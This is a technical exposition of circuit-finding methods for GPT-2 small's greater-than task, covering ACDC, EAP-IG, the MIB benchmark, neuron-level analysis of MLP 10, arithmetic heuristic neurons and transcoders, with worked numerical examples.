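A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, one run kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the circuit previously found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types.

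ACDC's success depends on its settings. Conmy and colleagues found that results were very sensitive to the choice of altered prompts, and in one case also depended on the order in which ACDC visited the connections. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly with altered prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly with zero ablation. Settings that work on a task with a known answer may not work on a task without one.

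### EAP and EAP-IG: estimating the effects

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For a connection from component *u* to a later component *v*, let *z<sub>u</sub>* be *u*'s output on the original prompt *s*, and *z′<sub>u</sub>* its output on the altered prompt. The attribution score is

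$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here *L* is a loss, usually the negative of the task score, and ∇<sub>v</sub>*L* is its gradient with respect to *v*'s input. The first factor is how much patching would change the value passed along the connection, and the second is how sensitive the loss is to small changes in that input. Their product approximates how much patching the connection would raise the loss. Scoring every connection in the model takes only a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass on the original.

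The approximation fails where the loss is flat around the original value. In a hypothetical example, a connection carries a single number *z*, which is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the loss is −min(*z*, 1). Patching would raise the loss from −1 to 0, but the gradient at *z* = 3 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero.

In their 2024 paper, Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over *m* inputs that lie between the two prompts. With *e* and *e′* for the token embeddings of the original and altered prompt, the score is

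$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

If the number in the example changes in proportion to the embeddings and *m* is 5, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at the first value and zero at the others, so the average is −0.2, and multiplying by the change of −3 gives a score of 0.6. This is still below the true effect of 1, but the connection no longer looks irrelevant. With *m* = 1 the formula reduces to EAP. On the greater-than task, two steps gave unfaithful circuits and anything above two worked about equally well; Hanna and colleagues chose five.

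To build a circuit from the scores, they started at the logits and repeatedly added the connection with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit. Using absolute values keeps connections that work against the right answer. For small greater-than circuits, EAP-IG's faithfulness was about 0.1 higher than EAP's. The gap was much wider on subject-verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. EAP had missed one crucial connection, from the token embeddings to MLP 0.

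The reason EAP-IG works better is less clear than the example suggests. Its estimates correlate more closely with the true patching effects than EAP's do, at above 0.8 on every task, but its average error is hardly smaller. Averaging the gradients on the two prompts works about as well as EAP-IG on every task except agreement.

Results in the same paper are a good reason not to judge a search method by its overlap with a reference circuit. A circuit can contain most of the right components and still have low faithfulness if the connections between them are missing. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the components in the manual greater-than circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.51, and the equivalent circuit for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of 0.

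### Greater-than is an easy case

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, compared ACDC and EAP-IG on GPT-2 small by how many connections each needs to reach a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Khadka computes faithfulness from the KL divergence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the fully ablated model, and uses 20 pairs of prompts per task.

| Task | ACDC | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 |
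| Greater-than | 84 | 100 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 163 | 700 |
| Indirect object identification | 211 | 1,000 |

On greater-than, the fast method comes close to the slow one, which needed 4,383 runs of the model. On the last two tasks, the fast method's circuits are four to five times larger. Khadka's explanation is that gradient estimates rank connections well when a few of them account for most of the behavior, and badly when the behavior depends on many. ACDC can also fail: on a task about capital cities, it never scored above 0.72 at any threshold Khadka tried.

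Khadka's own method uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy that removes connections on many tasks. Its greater-than circuit has 464 connections. Khadka places the policy between the two baselines. Once trained, it needs fewer runs of the model than ACDC, though ACDC's circuits are usually smaller. EAP-IG needs far less compute than the policy but finds larger circuits on most tasks. The policy's advantage is that it can be reused on new tasks. The comparison shows that a small, faithful greater-than circuit is fairly easy to get, so finding one is only weak evidence that a new search method works well.

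### What a single node hides

All the searches described so far treat an MLP layer as one node, which largely determines how much they can explain. The resulting graph is much more detailed about attention than about what the MLP layers do. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections at this level. Of these, 31,320 lead into attention heads, since each head has separate inputs for queries, keys and values, and only 1,014 lead into MLP layers.

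In the greater-than circuit, MLPs 8 to 11 each feed all the later ones. A connection from MLP 8 to MLP 9 carries 768 numbers, and its score reflects how much they matter but not what they represent. The score also doesn't separate neurons that favour the right answer from neurons that oppose it, and their effects may partly cancel within the layer. When Hanna and colleagues patched the neurons of MLP 10 one by one, most had almost no effect on the task, yet the circuit includes all 3,072 of them.

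Splitting every MLP layer into its neurons would give a graph with about 633 million connections, nearly 20,000 times as many as when each layer is kept whole. ACDC couldn't test them individually in any reasonable time. Gradient methods could still score the neurons, but someone would then have to interpret the ones they select. In practice, searching over whole layers first narrows down which MLP layers to examine internally.

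### How MIB compares search methods

Researchers studying circuit search have mostly chosen their own tasks and scores, which makes their results hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. One of its two tracks covers circuit search, and the other covers methods for finding a particular concept in a model's activations.

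MIB's circuit track uses four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 small gets 92 per cent of the indirect-object prompts right and at most 10 per cent on any other task, so the benchmark uses it only for indirect object identification, whose reference circuit consists of attention heads. The track doesn't include greater-than, so MIB gives no direct evidence about how well a method handles the MLP layers in that circuit.

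Instead of scoring one circuit, MIB scores a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them. With *f*(*C<sub>k</sub>*) for the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion *k*, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, even when they outperform the full model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's in either direction, so 0 is best. CMD is better for explaining the whole mechanism because it also penalises a circuit for leaving out components that work against the right answer.

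Both scores give equal weight to equal ranges of *k*, so circuits with up to 1 per cent of the connections make up only a hundredth of the area. In GPT-2 small, 1 per cent is about 325 connections, so the greater-than circuits of 68 to 100 connections would all fall in that hundredth. A method could fail completely at the sizes a person can read and still get a CMD below 0.02. Faithfulness at each small size is more informative than either score for anyone who plans to interpret the result.

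EAP-IG did best on average among the methods that Mueller and colleagues tested. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, it had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Methods that select whole components did poorly (0.27 at best on the same task), partly because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing connections. Actually patching each connection worked very well in GPT-2 small (0.02) but poorly in Qwen (0.49). Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples, as the method is slow. They also point out that it tests connections one at a time and may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

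MIB allows a circuit to include part of a component. It counts each of the 768 coordinates of an MLP layer's output as 1/768 of the layer's outgoing connections. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are different from the layer's 3,072 hidden units, so the measure doesn't directly apply to a circuit made of hidden units.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and Arad, Belinkov and colleagues scored the results on test data the teams couldn't see (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

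Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. One of their entries averaged the scores of EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. A second used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns by gradient descent which connections to keep. The third averaged all four sets of scores and did best, with a mean CPR of 1.83 over three model-task pairs, against 1.59 for EAP-IG alone. Both had a mean CMD of 0.03, so the third entry's circuits performed the task more strongly but matched the model no more closely.

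Another team, led by Nikankin, improved how scores are turned into a circuit. They recomputed the EAP-IG scores on resampled training data and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. Arad and colleagues report especially strong CMD scores for this entry, including 0.01 for indirect object identification in Qwen. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama, its CMD was 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. The third team, led by Brunello, scored entire paths from input to output. Their method's CMD on indirect object identification was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits.

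Some of the differences are too small to mean much. Mondorf and colleagues report CMDs of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.05 for EAP-IG on their three combinations in the hidden test data. Arad and colleagues list 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08, the same figures Mueller and colleagues published earlier. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between an entry and the baseline could come from the choice of test data.

Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the score. They didn't compare running times, although edge pruning needs 1,000 training steps for each task and EAP-IG needs only a few passes over the data. EAP-IG is a sensible default for a first search on a small model, with ACDC or direct path patching as a check on the most important connections.

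## Reading a layer through its neurons and weights

The greater-than circuit treats MLP 10 as a single node, so it doesn't explain how the layer turns a start year into a preference for later years. To find out, Hanna and colleagues looked at the layer's individual neurons. They chose MLP 10 because most of its effect on the logits is direct, so a neuron's output vector shows which years the neuron makes more likely.

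### The neurons of MLP 10

Hanna et al. patched the direct route from each of the layer's 3,072 neurons to the logits and found only a few that mattered. They then used direct logit attribution to plot each of these neurons' contributions to every end year for every start year. We can compare each neuron's grid with the grid for the whole layer.

None of the ten most important neurons computes greater-than by itself. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for other start years. The fourth raises later years whatever the start year is. The tenth lowers all end years when the start year is among the last ten or so. A neuron that lowers all years equally can't help the model choose between them, so its effect on the score probably comes from shifting probability between years and other tokens.

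When Hanna and colleagues added up the contributions of the top ten neurons, a rough version of greater-than appeared. The pattern was much clearer with the top 100 or 200, and the logits rose consistently from the start year to the next.

Direct logit attribution leaves out the rescaling at the end of the model, which could distort these plots. As a check, Hanna and colleagues patched the direct routes of all ten neurons together and recorded how the real logits changed. The patterns were the same except in size.

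### Why the boundary needs several neurons

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so the start year can only change how much the neuron scales it. An invented example with three neurons and four possible end years shows how summing the neurons' outputs overcomes this limit.

| Contribution | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron C | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
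| Start year 50: A + B | −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Start year 70: A + B + 2C | −4 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

For start year 50, the activations are 1, 1 and 0, and the two valid years get the highest scores. For start year 70, the activations are 1, 1 and 2, and 80 gets the highest score, so the boundary has moved even though the output vectors are the same.

On its own, neuron C would also give a valid top answer for both start years, because it always scores 80 highest. But for start year 50 it would score 60 no higher than 20. The model that always answers 99 has the same fault.

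The example also suggests why ten neurons give only a rough result. Each neuron adds one fixed pattern over the end years. The task has 97 start years, each with its boundary in a different place, and no sharp step is a linear combination of the others. A layer would therefore need at least 97 neurons to produce a perfect step for every start year. Fewer neurons can only approximate the steps, with blurred boundaries.

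Patching neurons one at a time can also underestimate their importance. Suppose the four scores in the table are the only logits and all three neurons are inactive on the 01 prompt. For start year 50, the probability difference is 0.86. Patching A lowers it by 0.10 and patching B lowers it by 0.58, but patching both lowers it by the full 0.86. Patching A alone has little effect because B still maintains most of the difference. A ranking based on single patches can therefore miss neurons that compensate for each other.

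### How much of the layer this explains

The analysis covers only MLP 10's direct effect on the logits. This is the larger part of the layer's effect, but MLP 10 also acts through MLP 11, and the ranking would miss any neuron that matters only by that route. For MLP 8, whose effect is mostly indirect, the same procedure would miss most of what the layer does. Hanna and colleagues report seeing neurons combine in the same way in the other MLP layers, but they describe only MLP 10 in detail, and they present the sums as plots. A stricter test would run the circuit with only the top 10, 100 or 200 neurons of MLP 10 intact and report the probability difference and cutoff sharpness.

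Reading a layer for one task also leaves most of its other work unexplained. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) tried to describe all of MLP 11 in GPT-2 small, using 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Balogh gives names and roles to 27 neurons and leaves about 3,040 unexplained.

Two of Balogh's results show that caution is needed when naming neurons, because neurons with a clear activation pattern or a large output can have little effect on the model's predictions. One neuron is strongly active on 11.3 per cent of tokens and reliably indicates that a group of others is active too, but setting it to zero changes the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by less than 0.1 per cent. On those same tokens, five neurons that fire almost in unison account for 54 per cent of the size of the layer's output. Removing them raises perplexity by 0.2 per cent, while removing ten neurons with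 less than half as much output raises it by 1.3 per cent.

### Years lie in order, but the order may not matter

To examine what the MLP layers receive as input, Hanna and colleagues took one prompt for each of the 97 start years and recorded the vectors at the last token position. They used principal component analysis to plot these vectors along the two directions in which they varied most. In the inputs to MLP 8 and the other MLP layers in the circuit, the start years lie in order along a curve. The years are also in order in the output of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, but not in the output of head 7.8, which is outside it. The model's embeddings of the year tokens are already ordered, except that 02 to 09 form a separate group.

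Two experiments failed to confirm that GPT-2's MLP layers read the start year's position from this curve. The idea had a precedent in a small transformer trained on modular addition, whose number representations became ordered only once it began to generalise beyond its training examples. But when Hanna and colleagues removed the directions they had found in GPT-2, performance hardly changed. They then used LEACE, a method that alters vectors so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen property from them, to erase the start year from the attention heads' output. The probability difference fell from 81.7 per cent to 64.7 per cent, whereas giving the whole circuit the 01 prompt had lowered it to −36.6 per cent. Most of the information about the start year therefore seems to have survived the erasure.

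This has at least two possible explanations. The heads also raise the start year's own token above all others, and that signal could identify each year separately. The order visible in the plot, which covers only two of 768 dimensions, might then be a by-product of similar embeddings for neighbouring years. Alternatively, the MLP layers might use information that linear erasure leaves behind, since their neurons are nonlinear.

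The neuron plots don't distinguish between these explanations. They show which end years a neuron raises and for which start years it is active, but not what in the input activates it. For example, the third neuron's plot would look the same whether it responds to a position on the curve above 50 or to each of about fifty years individually. MLP 10's output is therefore fairly well explained, but how the layer reads its input is not, so it is still unclear whether the layer compares numbers or looks up memorised sets of later years.

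### Partial rules in arithmetic

Larger models seem to do arithmetic in a similar way, by adding up the outputs of many neurons that each follow a partial rule. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They chose numbers that give a single-token answer, and located the circuit by patching whole heads and MLP layers. In Llama 3 8B, a few heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers from the middle of the model onwards produce the answer.

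Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons in these layers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation. Many of the important neurons had recognisable activation patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the model's scores for numbers in that range. Others depend on only one of the two numbers in the problem, for example on whether it is even, and often pass information to later layers without directly raising the score of any answer. The researchers call such rules heuristics.

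To label neurons systematically, they proceeded as follows:

1. They measured a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers.
2. For rules about the result, they multiplied each activation by the amount that the neuron's output vector adds to the correct answer.
3. They listed the prompts with the highest values and compared them with the prompts that a given rule should cover.
4. If the overlap was above 0.6, they assigned the rule to the neuron.

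This labelled 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. The figure depends partly on the threshold and on the list of rules. The researchers wrote the list after looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that human expectations may have shaped it.

The better evidence comes from ablation. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all neurons labelled with a given rule, accuracy on the prompts covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and fell less on other prompts. Removing neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. The labels therefore predict which neurons the model relies on for a prompt. No one has used the plots for MLP 10 to make this kind of prediction.

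They also help predict mistakes, though less than one might expect. Wrongly answered prompts had more applicable neurons than correctly answered ones, but together these neurons raised the right answer slightly less. An explanation based only on which rules apply would miss this because it leaves out the strength of each contribution.

### The same neurons in words and code

A neuron that follows an arithmetic rule should follow it however the problem is phrased. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this on three Llama 3 models with one to eight billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and ranked the late-layer neurons separately for each format.

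The three rankings agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less further down. Ablating the shared neurons damaged performance in all three formats, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect. When the researchers drew the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer, keeping only those neurons in the late MLP layers was nearly enough for addition and subtraction. They left all attention heads and the earlier MLP layers intact, so the result doesn't show that the neurons can do arithmetic alone.

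Both studies measure faithfulness using the correct answer's logit divided by the highest logit, which can make a circuit look better than it is. If a circuit gives the correct answer a logit of 19 and a wrong answer a logit of 20, the ratio is 0.95. If the ratio is 0.5 for the fully ablated model and 1 for the full model, faithfulness is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.9, even though the circuit gives the wrong answer.

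Naganna and colleagues also looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one, only at the last token. In Llama 3 8B, this repaired over 97 per cent of failures in symbolic addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none.

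They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, but the experiment may not establish this. In this model, a linear classifier can recover the answer from the last position in more than half of cases from layer 19 onwards, and the copied activations come from neurons in layers 16 and above. Some of these activations may therefore already contain the answer, in which case copying them would repair the output even if the model computes the answer differently in the two formats.

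The neurons' labels changed more between formats than the set of contributing neurons did. On average, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, with 53.9 per cent for addition and 20.1 per cent for multiplication. Partial agreement was much higher. For any two formats, the types a neuron had in both made up 75 per cent of all those it had in either. So the same neurons contribute across formats, but a label based on symbols alone doesn't fully describe what a neuron does.

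These studies make it more plausible that GPT-2's greater-than neurons are an example of something general, but they don't confirm it because they used much larger models and different tasks. Two similar experiments would strengthen the account of MLP 10. The first would label its neurons by the start years they respond to and check that ablating them hurts performance most on those years. The second would repeat the test on the prompts about prices.

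### Directions that cut across neurons

Neurons are not the only units that the weights provide. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split each weight matrix into its singular directions and tested the result on GPT-2 small, with greater-than as one of three tasks. Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix *W* as a sum of simple parts:

$$Wx = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(p_k \cdot x)\,q_k$$

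Each part takes the input's component along direction *p<sub>k</sub>*, multiplies it by a fixed number σ<sub>k</sub>, and outputs the result along direction *q<sub>k</sub>*. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. For an MLP layer, Ahmad and colleagues decompose *W*<sub>in</sub> and *W*<sub>out</sub> separately because the nonlinearity lies between them.

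To find the directions that matter for a task, they give each one a number *m<sub>k</sub>* between 0 and 1. At 1 the direction receives its input from the original prompt, and at 0 it receives the input *x*′ from the altered prompt:

$$\sum_k \sigma_k\,\big[m_k\,(p_k \cdot x) + (1 - m_k)\,(p_k \cdot x')\big]\,q_k$$

Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers, with the model's own weights fixed, to minimise the KL divergence from the full model's output plus a penalty on the sum of the *m<sub>k</sub>*. The penalty pushes the *m<sub>k</sub>* of unneeded directions towards 0.

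| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Gendered pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.86 |

The low exact match for greater-than is hard to interpret. If it counts how often the reduced model gives the full model's top answer, many mismatches could be harmless, because dozens of years are valid answers. But they could be errors, and the paper lists no accuracy for this task. A probability difference would show which they are.

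The method has a more basic gap when it comes to explaining MLP layers. On greater-than, Ahmad and colleagues interpret directions only in heads 9.1, 6.9 and 5.5, and give no comparable reading of any direction in MLPs 8 to 11. They find, for instance, that one direction in head 9.1 gives the start year its highest attention score on every prompt. Another does so on 90.9 per cent of prompts, yet its learned *m<sub>k</sub>* is almost zero, so here too a clear pattern doesn't guarantee that the model needs the component.

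The directions would be difficult to interpret individually because each neuron applies its nonlinearity to a mixture of all the input directions, so no input direction leads to its own output direction. The model's concepts also may not lie at right angles to each other. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge having no formal justification for treating singular directions as meaningful units. For now, the method helps locate the computation by showing that a small part of the weights can approximate GPT-2's output on the task.

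### Splitting a neuron by its vocabulary

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, keep the neuron as the starting point and try to separate its several meanings. Their method, ROTATE, needs no text and doesn't run the model. It multiplies one of a neuron's weight vectors by the output vocabulary matrix *U* and analyzes the resulting scores for all tokens.

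The method relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme and the rest are close to the average. If a vector raises the score of one token out of ten and leaves the others at zero, the kurtosis of its scores is 8.1. If it raises five of the ten equally, the kurtosis is 1. Avrahamy and colleagues found that neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept tend to have high kurtosis. In Llama 2 7B, their median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers.

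Starting from a neuron's weight vector *w*, ROTATE searches for a vector *v* of the same length that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\!\big(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The first term favours vectors that single out a few tokens, the remaining terms keep *v* close to *w*, and λ sets the balance between them. After each search, the method masks the tokens that stand out most and searches again to find a different vector. Avrahamy and colleagues did this 50 times per weight vector and call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

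They tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel in words, then wrote 40 examples that matched the description and 40 that didn't. Between 46 and 71 per cent of channels passed, meaning that the matching examples activated the neuron significantly more. The pass rate for random descriptions was 17 to 25 per cent. Avrahamy and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it measures whether a description fits a neuron's activations, not whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Even in the best layer, 29 per cent of the channels failed. (The channels also did better than features from sparse autoencoders, although those autoencoders had been trained on the residual stream and not to split neurons.)

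ROTATE should also run on GPT-2 small, since it works on ordinary MLP layers, but it may not suit the greater-than task. A channel is easiest to describe when its top tokens share a topic, but for the neurons in MLP 10, the important information is how their effect changes from one year to the next. A channel description such as "two-digit numbers" could be correct and still omit the boundary. Hanna and colleagues' grid of start and end years shows these changes directly, but it works only when the researcher already knows which inputs and outputs to compare.

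### Training a more readable model

Another approach is to train a new model whose weights are easier to read. In a bilinear MLP layer, each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input instead of applying a separate nonlinearity σ. Its activation is (*k<sub>i</sub>* · *x*)(*g<sub>i</sub>* · *x*), where *g<sub>i</sub>* is a second input vector. The layer's effect on any output is a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates. These weights are the same for every prompt, so researchers can analyse them with linear algebra without choosing examples first. Weight-sparse training instead forces most of a model's weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with few connections to trace. Both approaches explain the new model rather than GPT-2 small, which may do greater-than by a different mechanism.

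## Replacing one layer with a transcoder

A less drastic alternative to training a new model is to train a readable substitute for just one MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Dunefsky and colleagues took this approach because features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) gave them no stable account of how an MLP layer turns its input into its output.

### Why SAE features don't connect across an MLP layer

Suppose we train one SAE on the vectors that enter an MLP layer and another on the vectors that leave it. Let *f* be the direction of a feature in the first SAE and *g* the direction of a feature in the second. To find out how strongly the first drives the second, we can ask how much the layer's output changes along *g* when its input moves slightly along *f*. In the notation used above for neurons, the answer is

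$$\sum_{i=1}^{3072} (g \cdot v_i)\;\sigma'(k_i \cdot x + b_i)\;(k_i \cdot f)$$

The first and last factors depend only on the weights. The middle factor is the slope of the nonlinearity, which is close to 1 for a strongly active neuron and close to 0 for an inactive one, so it changes with the input *x*.

No single number describes the connection between the input feature and the output feature, because the effect depends on which neurons the prompt activates. In an invented case with only two neurons, the two fixed factors multiply to 0.6 for the first neuron and −0.5 for the second. Each unit of the input feature then strengthens the output feature by 0.6 on a prompt that activates only the first neuron, weakens it by 0.5 on a prompt that activates only the second, and strengthens it by 0.1 on a prompt that activates both.

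### What a transcoder learns

A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network that takes the MLP layer's input and learns to produce its output. For an input *x*,

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry *z<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of one feature. Row *i* of *W*<sub>enc</sub> is the feature's encoder vector *e<sub>i</sub>*, which determines when it is active, and column *i* of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is its decoder vector *d<sub>i</sub>*, which it adds to the output. This is the same form as an MLP layer, but much wider. The transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues trained for GPT-2 small have 24,576 features per layer, eight times the number of neurons. The training loss is

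$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. The original model's weights don't change.

An SAE can have the same architecture and the same penalty, but its target is its own input:

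$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}(a) = \lVert a - \text{SAE}(a) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(a) \rVert_1$$

If *a* is the MLP layer's output, the SAE splits that output into features. Its encoder can be used to identify which features are present, but not how the layer produced them. A transcoder has to produce the output from the layer's input, so its encoder vectors offer a possible explanation of what in the input leads to each part of the output.

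### A fixed weight between two features

The gain appears when we trace one feature's effect on another. The input to a later MLP layer is a sum that includes the output of every earlier one. If a transcoder stands in for an earlier layer, its part of that sum is Σ *z<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>* plus a constant. A feature *j* in the later layer's transcoder takes the dot product of the whole sum with its encoder vector *e<sub>j</sub>*. The contribution of feature *i* to feature *j* is therefore

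$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed by the weights}}$$

Suppose feature *i* has an activation of 4.0 and the dot product is 0.5. Feature *i* then adds 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0 to feature *j*'s input. If everything else, including the bias, adds up to −0.8, feature *j* has an activation of 1.2. On another prompt, the dot product is still 0.5, but feature *i* might have an activation of 1.5 and contribute only 0.75. With the rest unchanged, the total is −0.05 and feature *j* is inactive. Because the dot product is positive and activations are never negative, feature *i* can only increase feature *j*'s input by this direct route, whatever the prompt.

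(The formula leaves out the normalisation step before each MLP layer, which divides the residual stream at a position by a number that varies with the input. This rescales all contributions to a feature equally, so their relative sizes don't change.)

The same rule extends to longer paths. Suppose an even earlier feature *h* supplied 3.0 of feature *i*'s activation of 4.0. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so *h* contributed 3.0 × 0.5 = 1.5 to feature *j* through feature *i*. The weights along a path are fixed, but this path contributes nothing on prompts where feature *i* is inactive, so which paths contribute depends on the prompt.

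### Through attention heads and back to the tokens

Features can also affect each other across token positions, through attention heads. A head multiplies the vector at a source position *s* by a fixed matrix *W<sub>OV</sub>* and adds the result to the target position *t*, scaled by an attention weight *A<sub>ts</sub>*. Its contribution to feature *j* is

$$A_{ts}\,\big(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\,x_s\big) = A_{ts}\,\big(W_{OV}^{\top} e_j\big) \cdot x_s$$

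To continue the trace, we treat the vector *W<sub>OV</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*e<sub>j</sub>* on the right-hand side as an encoder vector at the source position and take its dot product with the decoder vectors of earlier features there. If feature *i* has an activation of 4.0 at the source, the fixed dot product is 0.5, and the attention weight is 0.6, then the contribution is 4.0 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2.

There are far too many such paths to list. A feature in MLP 10 has 245,760 possible sources in the ten earlier layers' transcoders alone, and about 27 billion two-step paths lead to it through them. Dunefsky and colleagues use a greedy search:

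1. Choose a feature at one token position as the target.
2. Compute the contribution of every earlier feature at that position, and of every attention head from every position it can attend to.
3. Keep only the largest contributions.
4. Treat the source of each one as a new target, extend the paths by another step, and again keep only the largest.
5. After a set number of steps, merge the paths into one graph.

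A greedy search favours behaviour that runs through a few strong connections. Two hundred contributions of 0.01 add up to 2.0, the same as the single contribution in the earlier example, but the search would drop all of them in step 3. This matters for MLP layers because their neurons often work by adding up many small effects.

Once a path reaches the token embeddings, a researcher can describe a feature's input without choosing any text. If *W<sub>E</sub>* holds each token's embedding as a column, the vector *W<sub>E</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*e<sub>j</sub>* scores every token in the vocabulary by how much its embedding would directly add to feature *j*. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a de-embedding, and it is the input-side counterpart of direct logit attribution. Replacing *e<sub>j</sub>* with *W<sub>OV</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*e<sub>j</sub>* scores each token by how strongly it would activate the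 feature if a particular head attended to it.

### Do transcoders cost accuracy?

Fixed connections would be of little use if transcoders reproduced the layer much worse than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues trained both, with various values of λ, on GPT-2 small, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B. They then replaced the MLP layer's output with each reconstruction, ran the model on 3.2 million tokens, and measured the average number of active features per token and how well the model still predicted the next token. At similar sparsity, the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better.

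The comparison isn't quite even, because Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the learning rate for transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs. A separate search for the SAEs' learning rate might have improved their results. On the other hand, an SAE starts from the vector it has to reproduce, while a transcoder has to compute it, so a tie is a good result for transcoders. The experiment supports the conclusion that transcoders provide fixed connections with no obvious loss of accuracy compared with SAEs, but it doesn't show that transcoders are generally more accurate.

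Later results point both ways. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders sometimes reconstruct worse than SAEs, and that a skip connection fixes this without lowering interpretability scores. A skip transcoder adds a linear map from the layer's input straight to its output:

$$\text{TC}_{\text{skip}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

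The map preserves the main advantage, since a feature's effect on a later feature through *W*<sub>skip</sub> still has a fixed weight. But in GPT-2 small *W*<sub>skip</sub> would be a matrix of 589,824 numbers that is active on every token and has no features to label. A lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't mean that a person can read more of the layer, because some of the computation may have moved from the features into this matrix.

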